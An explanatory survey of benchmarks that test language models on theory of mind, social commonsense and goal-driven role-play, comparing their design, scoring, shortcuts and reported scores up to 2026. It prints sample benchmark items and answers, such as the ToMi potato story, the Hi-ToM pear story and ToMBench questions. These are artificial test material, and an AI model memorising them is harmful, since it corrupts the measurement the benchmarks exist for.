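# Social intelligence benchmarks for large language models: theory of mind, social commonsense and interactive tests compared

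## What these benchmarks test and how they are scored

A social intelligence benchmark is a set of problems about people, with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use it to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some benchmarks consist of short stories followed by a question. In others, the model plays a character and talks to another character. Researchers use the scores to compare models with each other and with people and, more contentiously, to argue over whether a model understands people at all.

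The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage other people, or "to act wisely in human relations". He distinguished it from abstract intelligence and from mechanical intelligence, which is skill at handling things like knives and boats. His definition covers both understanding and acting, and a test of one may be a poor measure of the other.

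*SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from Thorndike and sorts the existing benchmarks into three types: theory-of-mind tests modelled on clinical tests, tests of social commonsense, and role-plays in which the model pursues a goal. Tests of social norms fit this scheme less neatly but should also be included.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne test

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel or intend, and to distinguish this from what is true. Leslie (1994) credits the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

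Theory of mind is hard to test because people's beliefs usually match the world, and anyone who just reports the facts will also get the beliefs right. Psychologists get around this by asking about a false belief, one that no longer matches the world, usually because the person holding it missed a change.

The classic version is the Sally-Anne test. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted it from an earlier puppet play to find out whether autistic children have trouble attributing beliefs to others. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then answers three questions, which Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, word like this:

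- Belief: where will Sally look for the marble? (The basket.)
- Reality: where is the marble really? (The box.)
- Memory: where was the marble in the beginning? (The basket.)

Only the belief question is about Sally's mind. The reality and memory questions check for other reasons a child might get it right or wrong. A child who missed the move will say "basket" because they think the marble is still there, which the reality question reveals. A child who says "box" may have forgotten where the marble started, which the memory question reveals. The controls also make it harder to pass by guessing, since someone who picks between basket and box at random gets the belief question right half the time but all three right only one time in eight.

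Children get the story right by about age four, according to Leslie. Even with the controls in place, a child might fail because the task is hard in some general way. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes another check, which Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid before Anne moves the object, and the child has to predict where the object will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, like Sally's belief, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's thoughts. A child who also fails this task may have a problem that is not specific to reasoning about minds.

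Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. The order of belief is the number of minds in the question, so "Where does Anne think it is?" is first order and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is second order. Le and colleagues retell a second-order story that psychologists have used with children since 1985. Mary and John see an ice-cream van in the park, and the vendor says he will stay all afternoon. After Mary leaves, the vendor tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way there, the vendor meets Mary and tells her too. The question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and the answer is the park, because John does not know about the meeting. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) goes up to the fourth order, and cites the line "They don't know that we know they know we know" from the television series *Friends* as evidence that people do this in ordinary life.

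### Commonsense, norms and goals

Social commonsense is everyday knowledge of why people act as they do, how they will feel and what they will probably do next. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alex, who has just spilled food all over the floor. Alex will want to mop it up. Tasting it or running around in it is possible but unlikely. Predicting this requires only familiarity with how people usually behave, since the example involves no hidden information or false beliefs.

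A social norm is an unspoken rule about acceptable behaviour. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) records norms as rules of thumb, which are short statements that judge an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Norms vary between cultures, and the collection covers only the English-speaking cultures of North America.

Goal-driven interaction is conversation in which each side wants something. In one example from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. Doing well takes some theory of mind and some sense of what is normal, but also tactics, and the best next move depends on how the other person behaves.

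In static benchmarks, the model reads a fixed text and answers questions about it, while in interactive ones, its turns or choices change what happens next. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, call static benchmarks "passive" because the model only observes. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks in their survey are static.

### One scene as four test items

Suppose Ruth and Marek share a house. Ruth comes home, leaves her bicycle in the hallway and goes upstairs for a shower. Marek is expecting a new sofa, so he wheels the bicycle out to the back yard without telling her. Then it starts to rain.

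In **a false-belief question**, the model receives the story, probably in stiffer prose ("Marek moved the bicycle to the yard"), and is asked "Where will Ruth look for the bicycle?" It should answer with the hallway, and marking this requires no judgment. In both ToMi, which Le and colleagues built, and Hi-ToM, a program generates the story from templates along with the correct answer. Hi-ToM's program determines the answer by tracking what every character did. The model's answer is then checked against the correct one. ToMi also has a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which gives credit only when the model answers all the linked questions about a story correctly.

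The item becomes second order if Ruth saw Marek from the bathroom window and he didn't notice. She will now look in the yard, but Marek still thinks she will look in the hallway.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 2,860 questions in *ToMBench* by hand. The questions cover false belief, hints, irony, faux pas and many other topics. To settle the answers, one team member worked through another's questions and the two discussed any disagreements, bringing in a third person if they could not resolve them. Their final agreement was 99.4%.

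In a three-choice commonsense question, the model receives the scene and the question "How will Ruth feel when she finds the bicycle?" and picks one of three options: (a) annoyed with Marek, (b) proud of herself or (c) relieved that it is raining. Option (a) is clearly the best, but nothing in the story strictly implies it, and Ruth might just laugh, so people have to decide the right answer. For SocialIQA, crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) wrote the situations, questions and answers, and other workers then answered the finished items. The majority choice became the right answer, and the researchers threw out items with no majority. Marking is then automatic.

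Some benchmarks test how a model judges social norms. The model receives a situation, such as "moving my housemate's bicycle into the yard without telling her", and may be asked to write a rule of thumb that applies or to rate the action on a five-step scale from very bad to very good. The rating is scored against crowd workers' labels. A human reader, or a second program trained on the workers' labels, assesses a written rule. People may apply different rules to the same situation. One person might write "It's rude to move people's things without asking", and another "It's fine to clear a hallway for a delivery". Forbes and colleagues asked workers for one to five rules per situation, and they treat conflicting rules as part of what they want to record.

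In a role-play test, the model plays Ruth. It receives the scene, a profile of Ruth and her goal, which is to get Marek to promise never to touch her bicycle again. Another model, or a person, plays Marek, whose goal is to get the bicycle out of the hallway for good. Neither player can see the other's goal. In SOTOPIA, the players have up to 20 turns in total, and on each turn a player can speak, gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. There is no correct transcript to compare the conversation with, so human raters, or GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) in their place, read it and give each player seven scores, including one for reaching the goal.

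SocialEval scores role-play against a prewritten script. The script lists the lines a character could say at each turning point, gives each line a different continuation, and marks every ending as a success or failure for the character's goal. The model can only choose among these lines, so it can't say anything the scriptwriter didn't think of, but researchers will always agree on whether it succeeded because the endings are already marked.

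I would not call any of these four items *the* test of whether a model understands Ruth.

A program can derive the answer to the bicycle question, but people rarely encounter the question in that form in real life. People do argue about hallways, but how such an argument is scored depends on who reads the transcript.

### The seven benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Year | Who writes the items | What the model gives back | Where the right answer comes from | Human baseline |
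|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, Le and colleagues | 2019 | A program | A place | The program | None |
| SocialIQA, Sap and colleagues | 2019 | Crowd workers | One of three options | Majority vote of workers | 86.9% (development set), 84.4% (test set) |
| Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues | 2020 | Situations taken from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories; crowd workers wrote the rules of thumb | A rule of thumb, or labels for one | Workers' labels and ratings | None in the main results |
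| Hi-ToM, He and colleagues | 2023 | A program, with a check by hand | One option from a list | The program | None in the main results |
| SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4, with a check by hand | Turns in a conversation | No key; human raters or GPT-4 score it | Goal score of 5.95 to 6.15 out of 10, on 20 hard tasks only |
| ToMBench, Chen and colleagues | 2024 | The researchers | One of two or four options | Agreement among the writers | 85.4% averaged by task, 86.1% by ability |
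| SocialEval, Chen and colleagues | 2025 | Screenwriters | A choice among written lines | Scripted endings and labelled abilities | Goals: 61.84% (Chinese), 55.16% (English). Abilities: 80.22%, 79.08% |

### Reading a score

Chance level is the score that blind guessing would get. It is 33.3% on SocialIQA, which has three options per question, and about 6.7% on Hi-ToM, which has 15, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out. A score of 40% would be barely above chance on SocialIQA but six times the chance level on Hi-ToM. SOTOPIA's ratings have no comparable chance level.

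A human baseline is the score people get on the same items, and it depends a lot on who takes the test and how researchers calculate the score. For ToMBench, 20 graduate students divided up the Chinese version and scored 85.4%, which is also the baseline for the English version. A model that beats this score agrees with the answer key more often than those students did, but it may not be better at reading people, since some of the missing 15 points could come from items where the key is debatable. In SocialEval, the average participant reached the goal 61.84% of the time in Chinese, while the best individual results come to 100%, so "human level" could mean either.

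A shortcut is a surface pattern that gives the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require. A program that always names the first place in the story would correctly answer the question about Ruth's bicycle without representing Ruth at all. Le and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the reactions of the people around him.

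Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. It has been a problem for tests of humans too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story*, researchers spent decades looking for correlates of a popular social intelligence test from 1926, and by 1960 most serious specialists in mental testing had dismissed it. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that the field had been building and testing models without formally defining machine theory of mind.

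Ecological validity is the degree to which behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in the real setting. A model might answer the bicycle question correctly and still, as an assistant in the household's group chat, fail to take into account that nobody has told Ruth. Le and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their benchmark. They regard solving the benchmark as a prerequisite for a working theory of mind, which researchers would still have to evaluate in real situations.

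## False-belief stories written by a program: ToMi and Hi-ToM

ToMi was made to correct a set of stories published the year before. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) turned children's false-belief tests into short machine-written stories with questions. The set is known as ToM-bAbi, after bAbI, a collection of simple reading exercises for neural networks. Researchers at the time trained a small network on many such stories and then tested it on new ones. Every network that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested failed, and accuracy fell further when the test stories included random sentences.

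A year later, Le and colleagues trained three networks on the same stories and got scores of 90.7% to 94.9% on the harder version. They asked the original team about the discrepancy but got no clear explanation. Better tuning may be the reason. The discrepancy matters little, because they also showed that a program can score 100% without identifying any characters in the stories.

### Solving the 2018 stories with word order

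All the ToM-bAbi stories follow one script. Two people enter a room where an object is in a container, and one of them moves it to another container. In one story the people are Isla and Benjamin, and Isla moves a cabbage from a green pantry to a red drawer. The script has three variants:

- Benjamin leaves before the move. He will look in the pantry, and Isla knows that he will.
- Benjamin leaves before the move, Isla leaves after it, and Benjamin comes back. He will look in the drawer, but Isla still thinks he will look in the pantry.
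- Nobody leaves. Benjamin will look in the drawer, and Isla knows that too.

The only noise is an occasional line about a phone ringing. Le and colleagues wrote four rules that pick the answer by looking for a word in the question and then a position in the story:

- If the question contains "beginning", give the first place the story names for the object.
- If it contains "really", give the last place.
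- If it contains "look", give the last place named before the final "exited".
- If it contains "think", give the last place named before the first "exited".

If nobody exits after the object first appears, the "look" and "think" rules just give the last place.

In the second variant, Benjamin exits first and Isla exits later. Benjamin will look in the drawer, the last place named before the final exit. Isla thinks he will look in the pantry, the last place named before the first exit. The rules give both correct answers without using the name before the word "exited".

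### What ToMi changed

Le and colleagues made three repairs to ToM-bAbi, which had used a separate generator for each type of story. This left clues to the type. For instance, if a story didn't contain the word "exited", everybody's beliefs in it were true. ToMi uses a single random generator for all types. According to the pseudocode in the supplement by Le, Boureau and Nickel, it randomly picks the places, the object, the characters, who moves the object and who leaves. It also shuffles the order of events, so someone may leave before or after the move. The program tracks every character's beliefs as it writes, and uses them to classify the finished story as true-belief, false-belief or second-order false-belief. If it already has enough stories of that type, it discards the story and writes another. This rejection sampling gives equal numbers of the three types.

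The program also adds distractors. A third character may enter and possibly leave again, and the story may include up to two lines about a character liking or hating an object or container. These additions make counting exits or mentions of a place a much less reliable way to find the answer.

ToMi's last fix is to ask every question about every story. ToM-bAbi asked only one question per story, so a network could get better at belief questions by getting worse at reality questions without anyone noticing the connection. For a story with two characters, ToMi asks where the object is, where it was at the beginning, where each character will look, and where each believes the other will look.

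As a formula, joint accuracy is:

$$\text{Acc}_J(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\;\prod_{q\in Q_s}\mathbf{1}(\hat a_q=a_q)$$

Here S is the set of stories, Q<sub>s</sub> is the set of questions about story s, a<sub>q</sub> is the correct answer to question q and â<sub>q</sub> is the model's answer. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The product of a story's six indicators is 1 only if every answer is right, and the formula averages this product over all stories.

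### The potato story

One of the ToMi stories that Le and colleagues print goes like this, put into the present tense:

1. Oliver dislikes the kitchen.
2. Carter enters the porch.
3. Abigail enters the porch.
4. The potato is in the green suitcase.
5. Abigail exits the porch.
6. Abigail enters the hall.
7. Carter moves the potato to the green envelope.
8. Oliver enters the hall.

Oliver is the distractor. Abigail misses the move, so she thinks the potato is still in the suitcase. Carter saw her leave and knows she thinks this. Abigail has no reason to think Carter has moved anything, so she expects him to look in the suitcase too.

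The story has only one exit, and the last place named before it is the suitcase, so the old rules give "suitcase" for every belief question.

| Question | Right answer | Old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the potato? | Envelope | Envelope |
| Where was it in the beginning? | Suitcase | Suitcase |
| Where will Abigail look? | Suitcase | Suitcase |
| Where will Carter look? | Envelope | **Suitcase** |
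| Where does Carter believe Abigail will look? | Suitcase | Suitcase |
| Where does Abigail believe Carter will look? | Suitcase | Suitcase |

The rules answer five of the six questions correctly, or 83%, but their joint accuracy is zero. The question they get wrong doesn't involve a false belief, because Carter moved the potato himself and knows where it is. They get the question about Abigail right only because they treat every character as ignorant once anyone has left.

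### The 2019 scores

On all of ToMi, the rules had an average accuracy of 77.5% and a joint accuracy of 36.5%. The best network was the Recurrent Entity Network, which has a built-in mechanism for tracking the state of the world.

| | ToM-bAbi, harder version | ToMi, average | ToMi, joint | First-order false beliefs | Second-order false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-order rules | 100% | 77.5% | 36.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
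| Memory Network | 90.7% | 77.2% | 44.3% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Relation Network | 94.4% | 86.0% | 57.4% | 10.4% | 17.8% |
| Recurrent Entity Network | 94.9% | 90.6% | 66.8% | 55.0% | 36.6% |

The Relation Network scored 86% overall but answered only about one in ten first-order false-belief questions correctly. Guessing at random between the two containers would have scored far higher, so the network was presumably giving the object's real location. It also answered over 95% of belief questions correctly when the belief matched the world, as one would expect from a network that ignores beliefs.

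Joint accuracy reveals some of this. If the best network's errors had fallen on questions at random, its 90.6% average would have given a joint accuracy of about 55% (0.906 to the sixth power). It was actually 66.8%, so the errors were concentrated in certain stories. But joint accuracy treats all errors alike. A wrong answer about where the potato started fails the whole story, just as wrong answers to every belief question would. The separate scores in the last two columns are more useful for finding out whether a model has trouble with false beliefs in particular.

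The rules still fully solve 36.5% of ToMi's stories without distinguishing between the characters. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list of rules could solve the rest, though it would have to take the characters into account.

### Hi-ToM: more people, more nesting, and lies

Hi-ToM, by He and colleagues, also uses machine-written stories, but they are longer than ToMi's. The stories have five characters and average 26 lines and seven containers, compared with nine lines and two containers in ToMi. Each story has one to three chapters. In a typical chapter, the characters enter a room together and then take turns. Each may move the object and then leaves before the next one acts, so characters who leave later have seen more.

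Each Hi-ToM story comes with five questions, from order zero ("Where is the pear really?") to order four ("Where does A4 think A3 thinks A2 thinks A1 thinks the pear is?"). The model picks from a list of containers. The right answers are spread fairly evenly over the beginning, middle and end of the stories, whereas in ToMi the answer is always one of two places.

In half of the stories, characters also make deceptive claims after leaving the room, either to everyone or privately to one other person. He and colleagues wanted stories closer to real social life and some answers that a model could not find by picking the object's first or last location.

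Joint accuracy in Hi-ToM is cumulative. For example, a model gets credit for a third-order question only if it also correctly answered the zeroth-, first- and second-order questions about the same story. At the fourth order, it must answer every question about the story correctly, as in ToMi. The rationale is that properly working out what A thinks B thinks requires the ability to work out what B thinks.

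Joint accuracy can therefore never rise with the order. A model that got 80% at every order, with errors falling at random, would have a joint accuracy of 80% at order zero and 33% at order four. So a fall in joint accuracy is weak evidence that deeper nesting is harder, and ordinary accuracy at each order is better evidence.

### The pear story

Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella are in a workshop, where a pear is in a red treasure chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte leaves, and so does Benjamin, who has lost his watch. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella puts it back in the red treasure chest and leaves last.

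Aiden then announces to everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer, where it has never been. Emma privately tells Isabella something about a radish, which has no bearing on the pear.

To say who believes Aiden, the model needs a note that He and colleagues attach to every story. Characters see everything that happens in a room until they leave it. They tend to lie, and their lies don't change their own beliefs. They also tend to trust anyone who left the room later than they did, and everybody knows the order in which people left. Applying the note by hand gives these first-order answers:

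| Character | Order of leaving | Last saw the pear in | Believes Aiden? | Thinks the pear is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 1 | Blue suitcase | Yes | Blue drawer |
| Charlotte | 2 | Blue suitcase | Yes | Blue drawer |
| Benjamin | 3 | Blue suitcase | Yes | Blue drawer |
| Aiden | 4 | Blue crate | He made it up | Blue crate |
| Isabella | 5 | Red treasure chest | No | Red treasure chest |

Isabella's row would be the same under almost any theory of how people think, since she put the pear in the chest herself, but Charlotte's depends entirely on the trust rule. The rule is sensible in that someone who left later may have more recent information. But the same note tells the model that everyone tends to lie, and leaving later doesn't make Aiden more honest. If Charlotte knows that people in this workshop tend to lie, she might well ignore him and go on believing that the pear is in the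 suitcase. Real people would also consider whether Aiden has anything to gain and whether he has lied to them before. A model that answers "suitcase" has failed to apply a stipulated rule, which is different from misunderstanding Charlotte.

Some second-order questions are worse, such as where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. Hi-ToM assumes that anyone who makes a claim expects all the listeners to believe it, so the answer is the drawer. However, the note in its sample prompt omits this assumption. A model given only the note could answer the crate, reasoning that Aiden knows Isabella won't trust him because she left after him, and that she was watching when he last saw the pear in the crate. Both arguments are reasonable, but at most one can match the answer key.

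This doesn't explain away the low scores, because models also struggled with the stories in which nobody lies.

### The 2023 results

He and colleagues tested four models in 2023. GPT-4 did best with 59.0%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude-instant (46.0%), the open model Guanaco (32.2%) and GPT-3.5 (31.5%). Each figure averages the results from two prompts, one asking the model only to pick an answer and the other also asking it to explain its reasoning step by step.

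Having models explain their reasoning hardly helped. GPT-4's score rose from 58.1% to 59.9%, and the whole gain came from stories without deception, where it rose from 60.4% to 64.0%. On stories with deception, it stayed just under 56%. He et al. suspect that a false claim can mislead the model at one step and that later steps build on the mistake.

Joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four. Some of that fall comes from how joint accuracy is defined, but ordinary accuracy also dropped steeply.

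GPT-4's errors seem often to have come from dropping some of the names in a question and answering an easier one. Its second-order answer was the same as its first-order answer 72.4% of the time, although the two should have matched only 30.9% of the time. At the fourth order, 59.8% of its answers matched its first-order answer, when 22.2% should have. In 300 step-by-step answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, He and colleagues found the same kind of skipping, along with mistakes about the order of events and invented details. GPT-4 was also better at questions whose answer was the first or last container in the story.

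### MoToMQA and the claim of adult performance

A few months later, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Google, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They tested five models on a new benchmark, MoToMQA, and found that GPT-4 did about as well as adults on questions up to the sixth order.

MoToMQA consists of seven handwritten stories of about 200 words, each describing a social situation among three to five people. Each story has 20 statements to mark as true or false. Ten are about what the characters think, want or feel, and ten are about plain facts. Both sets cover the same range of grammatical complexity. The researchers did not publish the stories, to keep later models from learning them in training.

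Over 29,000 people in the UK took part, and each judged one statement about one story. On the mental-state statements, humans scored 90%, GPT-4 scored 89% and Google's Flan-PaLM scored 84%. The other three models scored at or near the 50% expected from guessing, and one of them, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything.

| Order, as Street and colleagues count | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
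| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |

Street and colleagues took the majority answer to each statement as the human answer, which makes the human score harder to match because a majority is usually right more often than its average member. The scores for individual orders are imprecise. Each is based on 14 statements, put to the models in four slightly different ways, so one statement that a model always gets wrong lowers its score by seven points. The only reliable difference between GPT-4 and people was at the fifth order, where people did better. Street and colleagues write that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at the sixth order, but they found no reliable difference there when they tested for significance.

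Several differences between the tests help to explain how the same model could look so good here and so poor on Hi-ToM:

- The orders are numbered differently. Street and colleagues count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so their sixth order has five minds in the statement and would be fifth order in Hi-ToM's numbering. It is still one level deeper than Hi-ToM goes.
- Guessing gets 50% on MoToMQA and about 7% on Hi-ToM. If chance is set to zero and a perfect score to 100%, GPT-4 has about 77% on MoToMQA and 56% on Hi-ToM. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21.
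- A true-or-false statement supplies the whole nested thought, and the model only has to judge whether it fits the story. On Hi-ToM the model has to work out a location for itself.
- The MoToMQA stories are about people with motives and feelings, and they contain cues such as a raised eyebrow. Hi-ToM's characters have no reason to move the pear, so the only way to know what they believe is to keep an exact record of who was in the room when.

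The last difference is probably the most important. People who are good at following gossip may still be bad at Hi-ToM. The two studies are compatible if GPT-4 was good at interpreting ordinary stories about people but bad at keeping track of many arbitrary details.

### Where models stand in 2026

Published ToMi scores from 2026 are mostly for older or smaller models. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 ToMi questions. The model scored 74.6% when it answered directly, 78.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 91.8% when it was told to work out first what the character does and does not know, in sentences like "Liam does not know Owen moved the radish to the bottle". These scores are averages over questions, and joint accuracy would be lower.

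GPT-4o's plain score on the false-belief questions was 80.2%, higher than its overall score, so it made proportionally more mistakes on the other questions. The 2019 networks, by contrast, were much worse at false beliefs than at anything else.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats ToMi as nearly saturated. It cites 2025 work in which models using step-by-step reasoning scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks. GPT-4o's 78.9% doesn't fit that description very well, but newer models' scores probably would. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put nearly 100% probability on the right container in a simple false-belief task, at both low and high reasoning settings. GPT-4o was erratic on the same task. A 2026 frontier model would very likely do well on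 ToMi, but this is an extrapolation from a similar task, and a published joint accuracy would be better evidence.

Hi-ToM has more recent results. Early in the year, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 74.7%, with a cap on the length of its output. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, then tested four newer models on 400 Hi-ToM questions, 80 at each order, with step-by-step reasoning:

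| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 88.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 93.8% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 58.8% | 76.0% |

All four models did far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, and their scores mostly no longer fall steeply with each order. GPT-5.4 did better at the fourth order than at the second. Surprisingly, it scored below Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. GPT-5.4 used only about 600 tokens (pieces of words) per question, compared with about 1,100 for Gemini 3 Flash, so it may have worked through the stories less thoroughly.

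Lei and colleagues then had the models follow a fixed procedure. Each model first lists the story's events and where everything is after each one. It takes the outermost person in the question, removes what that person could not have seen, and fills each gap with what the person last knew. It repeats this for the next person, starting from the version it has just made. After the last person, the model only has to answer where the pear is in the resulting version of the story. With this procedure, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 got 100%, and the other two models got at least 98.5%.

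That is close to how Hi-ToM's program finds the answers. The result suggests that models lost points on Hi-ToM because they made mistakes in tracking information, and that they have no trouble with the idea that one person can be wrong about what another thinks.

Yi and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They had GPT-4o convert stories into a formal list of actions and used an ordinary program to track the consequences. On a benchmark about people searching for things around the house, GPT-4o's score rose from 61.4% to 88.3%, above the human score of 82.5%. They conclude that models lose points on such benchmarks mainly because they make parsing and tracking errors, not because they reason poorly about beliefs. I am only partly convinced, since their program also records which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. Knowing who saw what is most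 of what it takes to know who believes what in a false-belief story, so the program takes over some of the belief reasoning too.

*Hi-ToM* counts the names in a question, but a question with many names isn't always difficult. In the pear story, Charlotte thinks the pear is in the drawer. Isabella thinks Charlotte thinks it is in the drawer, and Benjamin thinks Isabella thinks so, because they all heard Aiden's announcement. A model could ignore every name except Charlotte's and still answer correctly. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) introduces HopToM, a harder benchmark of 1,000 questions in which each level of nesting depends on its own event in the story, so skipping a level should no longer work.

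GPT-6 Sol scored 56.2% on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 36.5%. GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% of the first-order questions right but only 32.5% of the fourth-order and 36.0% of the fifth-order ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored 92.3% on Hi-ToM, scored 36.2%. These models answered directly, whereas Lei and colleagues had asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of Gemini's drop must come from the harder questions or the lack of written reasoning, but the published scores don't separate the two.

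## Test batteries drawn from psychology: ToMBench and CogToM

A model that answers every ToMi and Hi-ToM question correctly can keep track of who knows where an object is, but it might still miss a hint, take sarcasm literally or fail to notice that a remark was hurtful. Psychologists have separate tests for these skills, and in 2023 researchers began giving language models batteries of them.

Models also seemed to have memorized the old tests. When Chen and colleagues, who built ToMBench, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally-Anne test, both produced a close copy, with the marble, the basket and the right answer.

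### What is in ToMBench

ToMBench has eight tasks, all modelled on tests that psychologists use with people. Here is one story from each of four tasks, slightly shortened:

- False belief: Li Lei and Han Meimei find a sweatshirt in a cabinet. Han Meimei leaves, and Li Lei moves it to a handbag. Where does Li Lei think she will look for it when she comes back? (In the cabinet.)
- Hinting: Cao Sheng tries the dinner his partner has made and asks if they haven't bought salt for a while. What does he mean? (The food needs salt.)
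- Strange stories, which feature lies, jokes, sarcasm and the like: Lily breaks her mother's vase and blames the dog. Is she telling the truth, and why does she say it? (No, she wants to stay out of trouble.)
- Faux pas: Xiao Ming badly wants to win a writing competition but is away when the results come out. Xiao Hong, who won, tells him on Monday that his essay was "not bad, just a bit regrettable". Did anyone say something inappropriate, and did Xiao Hong know how much he wanted to win? (Yes, and no. A faux pas is a blunder, so the speaker doesn't realise that the remark will hurt.)

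In the other four tasks, the model explains a surprising emotional reaction, estimates a quantity from what someone says, picks a way to persuade someone, or interprets an ambiguous scene.

Chen and colleagues also sort the questions by ability. They started from ATOMS, a list of 39 abilities in seven groups that psychologists drew up in 2020 from tests for young children. They dropped the group about perception, which requires pictures, and a few mixed abilities, leaving 31. The eight tasks cover only 19 of these, so they wrote 390 more questions for the other 12.

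To avoid leakage, Chen and colleagues used no existing test items in ToMBench. They took ideas from posts on sites such as Reddit and Weibo, wrote the stories in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them without seeing the answers, and checked the English by hand. New wording gives only limited protection, though, because the false-belief stories still have someone moving an object while someone else is away. GPT-4 beat the human participants on that task, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it had learned the pattern from older tests. The questions have also been public for some time, so newer models may have seen them.

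Some models favour an option because of its letter or position. The team therefore gave most models each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and took the most frequent choice as the model's answer. They ran GPT-4 only once because, in a pilot, its answers had hardly changed with the order.

### The 2024 gap between GPT-4 and people

GPT-4 did best of the ten models in 2024, averaging 75.3% over the eight tasks. The graduate students who served as the human baseline scored 85.4%, which was 10.1 points higher. The gap was 16.2 points in joint accuracy.

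Most of the overall gap has since closed. In early 2026, Gong and colleagues reported 81.8% for o3, the OpenAI reasoning model from the previous section. The progress is uneven, as four of ToMBench's six groups of abilities show:

| Ability group | Students | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 89.3% | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Intention | 90.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Non-literal communication | 89.0% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
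| Knowledge | 82.2% | 52.1% | 61.7% |

The students took the Chinese version, while the GPT-4 scores are for the English one. The two teams may also have averaged the questions differently, so small differences in scores mean little. The 20-point gap on knowledge is too large to explain that way.

The knowledge questions are about what a character could or couldn't know. In one of them, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station without plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends down, and test-takers must choose what it might be imitating. It can't be a sunflower or a person smelling a rose, so the best answer is a robot bending over to pick something up. The students got 93.3% of such questions right. The two versions of GPT-4 scored 26.7% and 3.3% in English, where guessing would get 25%. A score as far below chance as 3.3% means that something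 in the questions led the model to wrong answers. In Tinklo's case, it was clearly the story's mention that the movements look like flowers in the wind.

Other knowledge questions look more like arithmetic. In one, almost every letter to Laura's company contains a cheque. She receives five letters, opens three and reports that two contain cheques. The question asks how many of the five contain one. The answer is four, and the students got only 75.5% on this task. EPITOME, a smaller battery that Cameron Jones, Sean Trott and Ben Bergen introduced in 2023, also includes the task, and models did poorly on it there too.

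### Psychologists' own tests and the faux pas puzzle

ToMBench puts every question in multiple-choice form. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to the original tests by letting the models answer in their own words and scoring the answers by the rules psychologists use for people. They ran five tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, with 15 separate chats per test, and compared the results with those of 250 people, about 50 per test. Follow-up experiments brought the number of participants to 1,907.

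| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Better than people | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
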